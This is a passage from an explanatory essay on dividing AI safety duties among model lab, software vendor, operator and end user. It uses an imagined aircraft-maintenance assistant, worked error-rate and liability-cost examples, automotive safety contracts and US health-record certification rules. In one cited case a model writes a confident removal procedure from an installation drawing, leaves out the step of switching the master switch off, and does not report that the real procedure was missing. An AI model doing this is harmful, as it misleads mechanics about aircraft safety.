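# Who should carry which safety duty when an AI system's evidence is split between lab, vendor, operator and user

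## Four parties and the evidence each one holds

Most AI products that people use at work come from more than one organisation. One company trains the underlying model, another writes software around it, and the organisation that buys the software connects it to its own documents and gives it to its staff. Where the work affects safety, as in aircraft maintenance, medicine or driving, the law usually requires somebody to show that the product is safe enough to use. This takes evidence such as test results, records of changes and reports of failures. When several organisations build the product, the evidence is split between them, and the organisation that answers to the regulator may hold only a small part. Lawyers and engineers have not settled who should then carry which safety duty.

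The chains can be long. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 makers of large models and searched news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations with some tie to the business. Their map is incomplete because companies do not publish their private deals.

### A mechanic's assistant

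An airline's mechanics might use an AI assistant to trace faults. A mechanic types in a symptom, such as landing gear that retracts slowly, and a few seconds later the assistant gives a likely cause, the checks to carry out and the manual pages to consult. Four parties are involved: the lab, the vendor, the airline as operator and the mechanic as user.

The AI lab trained the language model, the program that writes the text. It runs the model on computers it controls and decides when to change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The vendor built the product around the model. The product consists of the screen the mechanic uses, the standing instructions (prompts) sent to the model with every question, and the retrieval pipeline, which searches a store of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The airline is the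 operator. It supplies the operational content (the manuals, procedures and records in that store) and has to keep it current. The licensed mechanic is the end user, who reads the answer, may check it, and decides what to do to the aircraft.

Operational content can run to many documents. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) lists the maintenance manual, the illustrated parts catalogue, service bulletins and airworthiness directives among the documents a technician must consult. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 62 sections of the manual and 11 further documents for a single connector in the anti-skid system of an Airbus A320.

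The airline here is imaginary, but similar products exist. Microsoft's *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025) describes TAMI, an assistant that searches 60,000 pages of documentation for technicians who service Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft. Comoglio's *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 Boeing introduced a maintenance platform built with Microsoft's AI tools. Airbus signed an agreement with the French lab Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation among the first uses. The four roles need not be four separate firms. Textron built TAMI and employs the people who use it, so it is both vendor and operator, and it gets its model through a cloud company that fits none of the four roles neatly.

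### Who knows what

| Party | What it knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | How it trained the model, its test results, the dates and contents of updates | What mechanics ask, and what they do with the answers |
| Vendor | How often the search finds the right passage; its own prompts | Why the model's behaviour changed; whether the airline's manuals are current |
| Operator | Which manual revisions apply, and which faults recur in its own fleet | Search accuracy on its own questions; changes to the model |
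| End user | How often mechanics check or overrule an answer, and what the fault turned out to be | Nearly everything behind the screen |

Of the four parties' evidence, outsiders have studied the lab's most closely. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that serve models over the internet. All nine offered dated or numbered versions of their models, and seven published numerical safety results. Only two kept a central list showing which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" points to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in service is the one in the safety report. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while repeatedly replacing the model behind it with newer ones. The survey covered only public documents, so a large customer with a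 private contract may know more than these results suggest.

Such changes can be big enough to matter. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite a report in which the lab Anthropic traced a drop in quality to three bugs, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests, although no customer had changed anything. They add that a customer who notices worse answers cannot tell whether the lab altered the weights, the safety rules or the serving equipment, or whether the variation is chance. A vendor cannot stay on an old version indefinitely, because labs retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems.

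Prompts are harder to trace than model versions. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each can see only what it added. The vendor knows the instructions it wrote for the mechanic's assistant but may not know what the lab's instructions tell the model to do in the same conversation. The airline may not know either set of instructions.

*A Knowledge Graph* (2026), a paper on helicopter troubleshooting, names outdated manuals as a threat to flight safety. The airline can't tell on its own whether the assistant is using the current manual, because it knows only when a revision arrived. The assistant keeps searching the old text until someone rebuilds the index, which the vendor does in a product like this. Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, describes a search tool for maintenance manuals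 that rebuilds its index once per revision and leaves out the text of procedures because it changes so often. To confirm that an answer rests on the current page, someone has to compare the date the airline received the revision with the date the vendor rebuilt the index.

The mechanic's row is the least documented of the four. Ha and colleagues review several studies in which technicians did not read the manual fully, because of time pressure, trust in their own experience, or manuals that are hard to use. An assistant might help by putting the page in front of them, but it might also make things worse. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who are supposed to judge an AI's suggestions will approve them without scrutiny. The vendor's logs can show that a mechanic opened the cited page, but not that he read it.

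### Certificates

A certificate is a formal statement by a public authority or a recognised private body that a product, organisation or person meets a set of requirements. The certificate holder is the party that received the certificate and is responsible if the requirements are no longer met. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks whether a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

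Not every set of rules leads to a certificate, and certificates differ in what they cover. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of road-traffic systems, compares three sets of rules that an AI product may face together. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an organisation can be certified under it. The EU AI Act is binding law. The risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary guidance. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it runs its AI work in an orderly way. That is useful to know, but an airline cannot learn from the certificate how often the search finds the right page.

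Suppose the airline in the example holds an approval to maintain its aircraft, the mechanic holds a personal licence, and the lab and vendor hold neither (real aviation rules are more complicated). If an inspector asks why the airline trusts the assistant, the airline has to answer. But for most of the facts in the table, the evidence holder, meaning the party that has the facts or can easily produce them, is someone else.

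### How many wrong answers get through

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Mechanics ask the assistant 10,000 questions, and an answer can go wrong in three places.

| Where it goes wrong | Rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The manual page is out of date | 1% of 10,000 | 100 |
| The search misses the right passage | 3% of the other 9,900 | 297 |
| The model misreads the right passage | 1% of the other 9,603 | 96 |
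| Total | | 493 |

If the mechanics catch 80% of the wrong answers, about 99 get through. If they catch 40%, about 296 do. Written out, with *d*, *r* and *m* for the three error rates, *c* for the share the mechanics catch and *N* for the number of questions:

wrong answers that get through = *N* × (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *m*)]

The catch rate has the largest effect on the result because it multiplies everything else. A lab that eliminated misreading would bring the 99 down to 79, but a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75% would add about 25, more than cancelling the gain. The catch rate is also the number we have the least evidence for.

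Suppose the lab updates its model and the misreading rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Misreadings rise from 96 to 192, the total rises to 589, and at the 80% catch rate about 118 wrong answers get through. If the 10,000 questions span a year, that is about ten a month instead of eight. Even if every one of those errors came to light, an airline would struggle to tell the increase from an ordinary bad month, and the lab may be the only party that knows about the update.

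### Why the separate figures do not combine

In the invented case, the airline can put each party's percentage straight into the formula because all the rates refer to the same 10,000 questions and each step counts only what the earlier steps left over. Real figures aren't measured this way, so the airline can't simply combine them.

The parties test the system on different questions. Ha and colleagues built an assistant for the Cessna 172 manual and tested its search on 400 questions, which a language model wrote and specialists reviewed. The right page was among the first five results 93.4% of the time, so the 3% miss rate above is somewhat optimistic. The figure was 100% for questions about specifications and 84% for questions about diagrams. The test set held equal numbers of four types of question. If half of an airline's questions concerned diagrams and the other three types shared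 the rest equally, the same software would miss the page almost 10% of the time instead of 6.6%. Both figures would be correct, because the vendor's is an average over a different mix of questions from the airline's.

Jo's tool also did worse with working mechanics than on test questions. On machine-written questions about Boeing 737 tasks, one version put the right task in the top five 90.8% of the time. With the same ranking model, the figure was 86.3% when ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline phrased the questions themselves. Some typed workplace shorthand such as "l2 ceiling pnl remove", which the search could not match to the official title. The manuals exist only in English, and the right task came up in the top ten for 95.9% of English searches and 86.0% of Korean ones. The technicians' trial was small, with ten tasks and 197 searches, and another part of the search software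 differed too, so the phrasing may not account for the whole gap.

The errors are also correlated, meaning that one makes another more likely or harder to notice. In an example that Ha and colleagues call a cascading error, someone asked how to remove a VHF antenna, the aerial for the aircraft's radio. The procedure is on page 337, but the search returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the installation, and four other wrong pages. The model composed a procedure from the drawing, with numbered steps and references to the figures, and did not report that the real one was missing. It left out the real first step, which is to set the MASTER switch to OFF. A lab that had tested its model only with the correct page would not have measured this behaviour, and the vendor's miss rate would not show how convincing the result looks to a mechanic.

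A single cause can change two of the numbers. *AI Assurance* describes business applications in which one question passes through several separate calls to a model, including one to rewrite the search query. Jo's tool uses a model to rank the search results. When Jo tried six models for the ranking, the right task came first for 72.6% to 79.2% of questions, depending on the model, although the share with the right task in the top five hardly changed. So an update at the lab can change both the vendor's search accuracy and the misreading rate. If the update in the invented example doubled both error rates, 176 wrong answers would get through, compared with 118 in the earlier calculation.

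The catch rate also hides a correlation, because it can depend on the type of error. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that mechanics catch 95% of search misses and misreadings, because the cited page doesn't support the answer, but only 20% of answers from outdated pages, because the page and the answer agree. Over the original 493 errors, that averages out at 80%, and about 100 get through, much as before. Now suppose the airline falls behind on its revisions, and 3% of questions lead to an outdated page. The formula with its flat 80% predicts that 137 errors would get through, but the true number would be 259.

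Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, make the general point that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold once someone combines them, particularly if the makers evaluated them against different criteria. A supplier can respond by stating its assumptions along with its figure ("97% on questions in English, with the current revision indexed"). Such a conditional guarantee is useful to the extent that the airline can check the conditions.

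### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues also named a limit that all four parties face, the accountability horizon, which is the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with in turn, but it may not know who is involved beyond that. The lab in the example has a contract with the vendor and may never learn that an airline is at the other end of the chain.

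Cobbe and colleagues argue that even an organisation that can identify everyone in the chain has incomplete information about what they do, because labs lack knowledge of the settings in which customers use their models and customers lack knowledge of training and testing. A sound risk assessment needs both. They conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough to carry one out reliably, and that regulation built on risk management is arguably the wrong tool for such chains.

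The mechanic's example does not fully support that conclusion. The airline can estimate the 4.9% error rate without looking inside the assembled assistant, by putting a few hundred real questions to it and having senior mechanics mark the answers. This test cannot separate the 493 errors by cause, and its result may no longer hold after the lab's next update. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the doubled misreading rate from fresh samples, the airline would have to mark roughly 8,700 answers before the update and as many after it. Re-running one fixed set of questions needs far fewer, and Chishti and colleagues recommend a version of that, with a rule that blocks a new model if its results fall below a set standard. In their small trial, a piece of code that one model wrote passed every test, and the next day the same model's code failed one. They suspected an unannounced change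 at the lab but had no way to confirm it.

Diagnosis therefore depends on information from further up the supply chain, which becomes less reliable as it passes between firms. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a developer who must explain a system's outputs but cannot probe the underlying models. The developer has to build the explanation from other firms' explanations, and it loses reliability along the way. Butt and colleagues describe the same problem in road traffic systems, where a model update that starts in the cloud can change how roadside equipment behaves and create a risk in the vehicle. Three organisations then each hold only part of the record.

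How far the horizon could move depends on why the firm can't see the facts. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a regulated firm may be unaware of risks that its suppliers built in. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A contract or statute can require them to disclose it, and Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, calls for information about development to pass down the chain and reports of problems to pass back up to whoever can fix them. In other cases the supplier does not know that it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when the parts work together, as with the antenna. A duty to disclose won't reveal these risks, because there is nothing to disclose until somebody runs the assistant on the airline's own questions.

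## Three rules for placing a duty, and the case for each

Regulators, industry groups and scholars have proposed three rules for deciding who has to run that test and who has to answer for the harm if nobody does. Under a single-holder rule, the certificate holder answers for the whole product and passes duties on to its suppliers by contract. A role-based rule makes each party answer for what it knows and controls. A shared-record rule lets duties overlap and requires the parties to write down who supplies each item of evidence.

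### One holder answers for everything

Regulators usually start from the single-holder rule. Reed and colleagues, who studied how British and EU regulators treat firms that use AI, explain that regulators do this because the regulated firm runs the service in which the AI system acts, even though it cannot control everything the system does. Under EU data protection law, for example, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must follow the rules and be able to show that it has. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument.

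The rule is easy for a victim or an inspector to use, because they have only one party to find and it cannot refer them to someone else. It also gives one organisation a reason to check the assembled product.

The holder gets what it needs from its suppliers through flow-down, which means putting the regulatory duty into a contract. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tells financial firms that outsource computing to require the supplier to disclose anything that could seriously affect its service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these requirements led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. An aviation regulator could likewise tell airlines to demand notice of every model change from their vendors, who would then have to get that notice from the lab.

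Reed and colleagues object that the duty holder is liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. They also find the rule weaker in practice, because a firm that followed regulators' guidance may only have to correct the failure for the future. The duty to achieve a result then becomes something like due diligence. An airline could follow all the guidance and still run an assistant whose error rate nobody has measured.

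### Each party answers for what it knows and controls

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry trade association, argues for the role-based rule in its 2026 paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It says that companies can only carry out duties that fit the information they have, that customers are safer when the firm best placed to spot a risk has to act on it, and that the rule gives lawmakers a framework that works in practice. BSA also points out that privacy law already makes a similar distinction between the firm that decides how to use personal data and the firm that processes it on instructions.

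BSA's developers, integrators and deployers correspond to the lab, the vendor and the operator. BSA expects the lab to describe problems in a model's design and training. It gives more duties to the operator, which would check that the system is used as intended, organise human oversight, review outputs, take complaints and watch for conditions that affect performance. BSA represents companies that sell software, and its version of the rule leaves most of the daily monitoring to their customers. That doesn't make the allocation wrong, since the airline is the party that sees the mechanics at work.

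Other versions put more weight on the suppliers. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft partly funded, would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. Under that approach, naming the airline as the system's owner in a document would not make it responsible for the lab's layer. The US government heard arguments for placing responsibility at each end of the chain. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable and that information should flow in both directions.

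### Duties overlap, and the parties keep a record

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) proposes a shared-record rule for software that infers people's mental states, such as a program that rates a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Under this rule, responsibility depends on control, reasonably available knowledge, benefit, capacity to reduce the harm, and foreseeable use. Several parties can share responsibility in different degrees, and no contract can remove it. A firm that fills two roles has the duties of both. Where several firms share control, they must record who supplies each item of evidence and each safeguard.

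The lab's basic duty in this scheme is to document the model's conditions and limits, support tracing and make feasible fixes. It does not have to validate every use a customer invents, but its duties grow if it designs, markets or supports a particular use, knows of a specific foreseeable one, or controls an important safeguard. The employer that uses the score must validate it for that purpose, and evidence about the model cannot replace that validation. Horiuchi offers the scheme as a way to classify cases and has not tested whether it improves outcomes.

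Carried over to aircraft maintenance, the three rules would deal differently with the lab update that doubled the misreading rate in the earlier example.

| Rule | Who has to notice the change | Who answers if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-holder | The airline, perhaps through a notice clause in its contract | The airline |
| Role-based | The lab, which made the change | The lab, if it knew or controlled enough to prevent the harm |
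| Shared-record | Whoever the record names: say, the lab for notice and the vendor for a repeat test | Every party with a duty over that item, whatever their contracts provide |

### The cheapest cost avoider

The role-based rule has a precedent in the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the aim should be to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises how the law should do this. It should put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily find the cheapest avoider and pay it to act.

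In the maintenance example, this fallback arguably places the duty on the vendor, which has contracts with both the lab and the airline.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the test goes wrong with AI because the doctor or driver at the scene looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over risks that other firms built into the system. Segal would put liability on the actor best able to observe, evaluate and manage the risk across all the system's uses, and looks for signs such as control over training data and monitoring equipment. A lab or vendor would often fit that description better than an airline or a mechanic. But the lab in the maintenance example rarely learns what the fault turned out to be, so it could fill that role only if the airline sent it the findings.

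*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) shows why a badly placed duty might correct itself. In its example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher must pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him an extra $3. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns more than the $3 plus his other costs. The law affects which of the two is richer, but not the number of cattle.

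The result depends on bargaining being free. Medema (2020) writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase did not regard this result as his central insight, and that the negotiations were little more than a "convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the older theory. Coase wrote that when bargaining is expensive, the law's initial choice of who bears the loss can decide what gets done.

### A bargain worth $150,000 a year

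Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's wrong answers cost an average of $400,000 a year and the airline, as certificate holder, bears the whole loss. The lab could halve the loss by spending $50,000 a year on testing and training its model for maintenance questions. The airline could cut it by a quarter by spending $150,000 on extra inspections.

| What happens | Remaining loss | Cost of prevention | Total |
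|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The airline adds inspections | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| The lab improves the model | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

If the two can bargain, the airline buys the lab's fix. Any price between $50,000 and $200,000 leaves both better off, and together they gain $150,000 a year. If the lab will not negotiate, the airline can only use its own measure, which costs $150,000 and saves $100,000, so a sensible airline does nothing and the $400,000 loss continues. If the law had placed the loss on the lab, the lab would have made the fix without being asked.

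Labs should not necessarily bear every loss, though. Suppose the airline could achieve the same reduction for $20,000 instead of $150,000. Now both should act, which cuts the loss to $400,000 × ½ × ¾ = $150,000 and the total to $220,000. A lab that bore the whole loss would make its fix, but the airline would have no reason to spend its $20,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economist Steven Shavell the general point that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of the loss is likely to spend too little on preventing it.

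Sharing the loss can solve this. Let the lab bear a share *s* and the airline the rest. If the airline acts, the lab's fix saves $150,000 in total, so the lab makes it when

*s* × $150,000 > $50,000, or *s* > ⅓.

If the lab acts, the airline's measure saves a further $50,000, so the airline takes it when

(1 − *s*) × $50,000 > $20,000, or *s* < 60%.

Any share between a third and 60% gets both parties to act. But a legislature would need to know these costs to choose the split, and the firms hold that information. A split also weakens each party's incentive, because a firm that bears half the loss will skip any measure that saves less than twice its cost.

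### What blocks the bargain

Coase pointed out that a bargain requires finding the other party, proposing terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that both sides keep to it. All of this is difficult in an AI supply chain.

Bargaining power is one obstacle, since a lab may have no reason to change its standard terms for an airline that brings in a tiny part of its revenue. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to resist promises about performance because the main risk is so unpredictable. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a related problem in which an online platform can block AI agents from acting inside a customer's account. Because the platform can use this veto to demand a share of the gains, the customer and the agent's maker invest less upfront. An airline that has spent a year fitting its manuals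 to one AI model could be in a similar position, although Zhang and Xu do not cover that case.

A lab may also refuse to reveal how it tests a model because the methods are trade secrets, and an airline that doesn't know which tests exist can't specify what it wants. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), EU law only requires labs to give high-level documentation to the firms that build on their models, and relies on written agreements under Article 25 of the AI Act to fill the gap.

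Bargaining is harder for many small customers than for one large one. Suppose twenty airlines share the $400,000 loss equally. The lab's fix would save each of them $10,000, so none would pay the full $50,000 alone. If all twenty split the price, each would pay $2,500 and come out $7,500 ahead, less its share of the cost of negotiating. But each airline would be tempted not to contribute, because the lab's improved model would serve it whether or not it had paid. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such free riders among the costs of negotiating.

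Sometimes the holder doesn't even know whom to approach, because the supplier lies beyond its accountability horizon.

A government can bypass the bargain by regulating the supplier directly. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and designated firms must test their own resilience and report to the financial regulators. Reed and colleagues warn that a lab with customers worldwide could face different duties in every country.

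### Where divided duties fail

The antenna error shows that harm can occur even when each party can defend its own part. The lab's model worked from the pages it received, the vendor's search stayed within its stated miss rate, and the airline's manual was current. Reed and colleagues accept that a failure can result from individually reasonable choices, which is a good argument for their decision to keep the regulated firm primarily responsible. BSA names no party to answer for the whole, an omission that matters most for errors like this one.

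Dividing duties also encourages firms to shift blame to parties further down the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds signs that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management to end users, who lack the practical control to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the result, in which the person who approves the last step is exposed to blame but the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error is not. In the maintenance example, the mechanic is the one who approves the last step.

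*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a remedy modelled on American "superfund" law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. Each contributor would be liable for its share of the harm unless it could show otherwise. A lab could then use good test records to clear itself, but would remain liable if it had kept none. EU product liability law addresses the same problem by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence.

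When a duty depends on what a firm knows, the firm can save money by not looking for faults. Suppose a $20,000 test has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that the lab would then have to fix for $50,000. Testing costs the lab $35,000 on average, and not testing costs it nothing as long as ignorance is an excuse. Suppose also that the fault, if present, would cost airlines $200,000 a year. The test is then worth running, because the expected gain of 30% × ($200,000 − $50,000) = $45,000 exceeds its $20,000 price, but the lab still has no reason to run it.

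Reed and colleagues describe this incentive among regulated firms, which produce evidence for a penalty if they monitor closely but can plead ignorance if they monitor lightly. What a firm finds for one regulator can also prove a breach to another. The single-holder rule therefore has this problem too, at least where penalties depend on what the holder knew. Horiuchi's wording would avoid it because it counts knowledge that was reasonably available, so a lab that could have run the $20,000 test would be treated much like one that had.

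Firms can also redefine their roles. BSA accepts that one company can be both developer and deployer, and that some integrators merely connect a model while others modify it. A vendor that modifies a model might claim only to connect it, and a lab might exclude aviation in its terms of use while trying to sell to airlines. Sources also define the roles differently. A "deployer" is the firm that adapts the model in the paper by Reed and colleagues, but the firm that uses the system in the EU AI Act. Tests based on what a firm actually controls, like those in *Law at the Speed of AI* and Horiuchi's scheme, are harder to evade but leave more for a court to decide.

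Under the shared-record rule, overlapping duties can make several firms pay for the same test, or let each assume that another has run it. The record is meant to prevent this, but a lab that refuses to negotiate a fix can also refuse to sign a record. Unless a law compels the lab to take part, the rule faces the same obstacles as flow-down.

### Conditional guarantees

Carmakers have long had to combine evidence from many suppliers. A driver-assistance system may use a camera, a radar, brakes and an engine controller from different firms. Since 2011 the industry has had an international standard, ISO 26262, for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. The standard is not itself a legal condition for selling a car in the EU, but most contracts with electronics suppliers require it, according to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline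 from the German electrical industry association.

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component built for reuse before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The supplier can't promise that the component will be safe in every vehicle, so it gives a conditional guarantee. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, works through the example of software that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a preset position.

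1. The supplier makes assumptions about the machine and its dangers. Here the arm might move unexpectedly, or a hydraulic leak might go unnoticed.
2. It derives safety requirements from them. One is that the arm must stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the preset position.
3. It states what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics add no more than 0.01 and the stored position adds no error, then the component's own accuracy of 0.01 keeps the arm within the limit.
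4. It tests the component and attaches the results to the guarantee.
5. The machine's builder compares the assumptions with the real machine and deals with every mismatch.

The last step gave different results for two machines. A giant loader that works only on closed sites did not meet the assumption about the hydraulics, so the guarantee failed. Its tasks don't need precision, so the stopping requirement was not a safety matter and the failure did no harm. A small loader that often works outside construction sites needed the precision. It had a better angle sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position, and the guarantee held. The supplier's test results were the same for both loaders, but they were valid evidence of precise stopping only for the small one.

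*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) adds a level of confidence to the condition and the guaranteed property, so the builder can judge whether the guarantee is strong enough. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that a component's environment includes everything outside it. The conditions can therefore concern other suppliers' parts, and one supplier's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption.

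### Who checks the assumptions

The supplier of a component developed out of context cannot check its own assumptions about the vehicle, so the firm that assembles the vehicle has to. The supplier gives that firm the information it needs to do so. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, lists this information as the assumptions, safety requirements, analyses and test results, along with a safety manual that explains how to install, configure and test the component.

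A carmaker and its supplier divide the work in a development interface agreement. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes the practice at Ford. For every document, the two firms agree who writes it, when it is due, how much of it the other side sees and how closely they review it. They also agree whether the supplier hands the document over or only shows it at the supplier's premises. On-site reading partly solves the trade-secret problem, since the carmaker can inspect evidence without taking a copy.

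The carmaker also sends a team to assess the supplier, and the team recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The supplier is responsible for its unit and the carmaker for the whole system. The arrangement thus combines all three rules by putting a single firm at the top, assigning duties according to each firm's work, and recording who supplies what. Frese and colleagues had tried their version in pilot projects at the time. Even here, independent checking has limits. ZVEI describes checks by project colleagues, then auditors, then an independent safety assessor, but notes that the industry has no qualification scheme for assessors and relies on their experience and reputation.

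*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) extends the chain of safety arguments to the operator. The supplier argues that its component is safe, the manufacturer argues that the system is safe for its intended use, and the operating company argues that the system is safe in its actual use. An assumption that no component can satisfy becomes a restriction on how the operator may use the system.

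For the mechanic's assistant, a set of conditional guarantees might look like this, with the error rates from the earlier invented example.

| Party | Guarantee | Assumptions | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The model misreads no more than 1% of passages | The passage is the right one; the vendor uses this model version | Vendor |
| Vendor | The search finds the right passage for 97% of questions | The index holds the current manual; real questions resemble the test questions | Airline, using the vendor's index dates |
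| Airline | The vendor receives each manual revision on the day it takes effect | The vendor rebuilds the index promptly | Airline and vendor, by comparing dates |
| Mechanic | The mechanic reads the cited page before acting | The answer cites a page, and there is time to read it | Airline |

Neither of the first two rows covers the antenna error. The lab's guarantee applies only when the search finds the right passage, and the vendor's guarantee allows the search to fail for 3% of questions, so no one has guaranteed the answers to those questions. Writing the assumptions down lets the vendor find this gap before a mechanic does. To close it, the vendor could ask the lab to guarantee that the model will report a missing procedure, test that behaviour itself, or tell the airline not to use the assistant for removal procedures.

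This is harder for AI than for a loader arm because labs change their models often, and Šljivo and colleagues require a fresh look at all of a component's guarantees whenever it changes. It is also harder because guarantees about a model's behaviour have to be statistical. *CUBICS* (2026) offers a method for machine-learning components in which the guarantee is a probability for each type of situation, revised as evidence comes in. The method has so far been evaluated only on single components. An airline would need to combine several to cover the assistant as a whole, and the method for doing that remains future work.

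## US health-record software: the duty to describe predictive tools, 2023 to 2026

A carmaker can require a supplier to state its assumptions as a condition of the contract. Since January 2025, American hospitals have been able to get a comparable document without negotiating for it, because federal rules require certified makers of health-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply. The duty is a condition of certification, so it doesn't bind uncertified firms. A new rule ends the requirement on 28 December 2026.

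### Why hospitals need certified software

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, medicines and test results, and staff use it to order treatment. The company that writes the software is the vendor and the certificate holder. The hospital is the operator, and its doctors and nurses are the end users.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), runs the certification programme. ONC-authorised bodies check each product against a list of criteria. ONC's latest rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the programme as voluntary, but in practice a vendor can hardly stay out of it. Nonalgorithmic's essay on AI in hospitals, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), explains that hospitals rely on certified software to take part in data-sharing programmes under Medicare,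 the federal health insurance scheme for older people. HHS (2023) reported that certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

A new criterion therefore affects almost every hospital in the country through its record vendor. It does not bind uncertified companies that sell hospitals separate prediction tools, or the labs whose models those tools use.

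### From every connected tool to the vendor's own

ONC calls these tools "predictive decision support interventions". The term covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. Typical examples are alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon. The definition is broad enough to include many uses of a language model. Each vendor decided whether its products met the definition, and ONC did not rule on individual products.

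In April 2023 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-1, that would have applied to any predictive tool that the record software "enables or interfaces with", including another company's alert that took data from the record and displayed its warnings there. If information about such a tool was missing, the record software would have had to say so. This was a fairly modest demand, because a record vendor can find out whether another firm has supplied the information even though it may not know how that firm trained its model.

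*Unveiling Progress*, by the health-software testing company Drummond Group, calls this criterion the most discussed section of HTI-1. ONC narrowed the criterion in the final version, which it released in December 2023 and published in January 2024 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The duty to describe now covered only tools "supplied by" the vendor as part of its certified product. *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, in Healthcare IT News, quotes the passage in which ONC also dropped the warning about other firms' missing information.

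ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for vendors seeking certification, counts a tool as "supplied by" a vendor if the vendor has "taken on stewardship and accountability" for it within the certified product. That includes tools the vendor or its subsidiaries wrote, and tools from other firms that the vendor offers as part of the product, for instance under a contract covering their use, but not a tool that the hospital gets elsewhere. This exclusion applies even if the tool runs on data from the record and the doctor sees its output on the record's own screens.

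For the excluded tools, the vendor only had to provide a blank form. Hospital staff could enter, change and read the information, and the vendor was not responsible for what they wrote.

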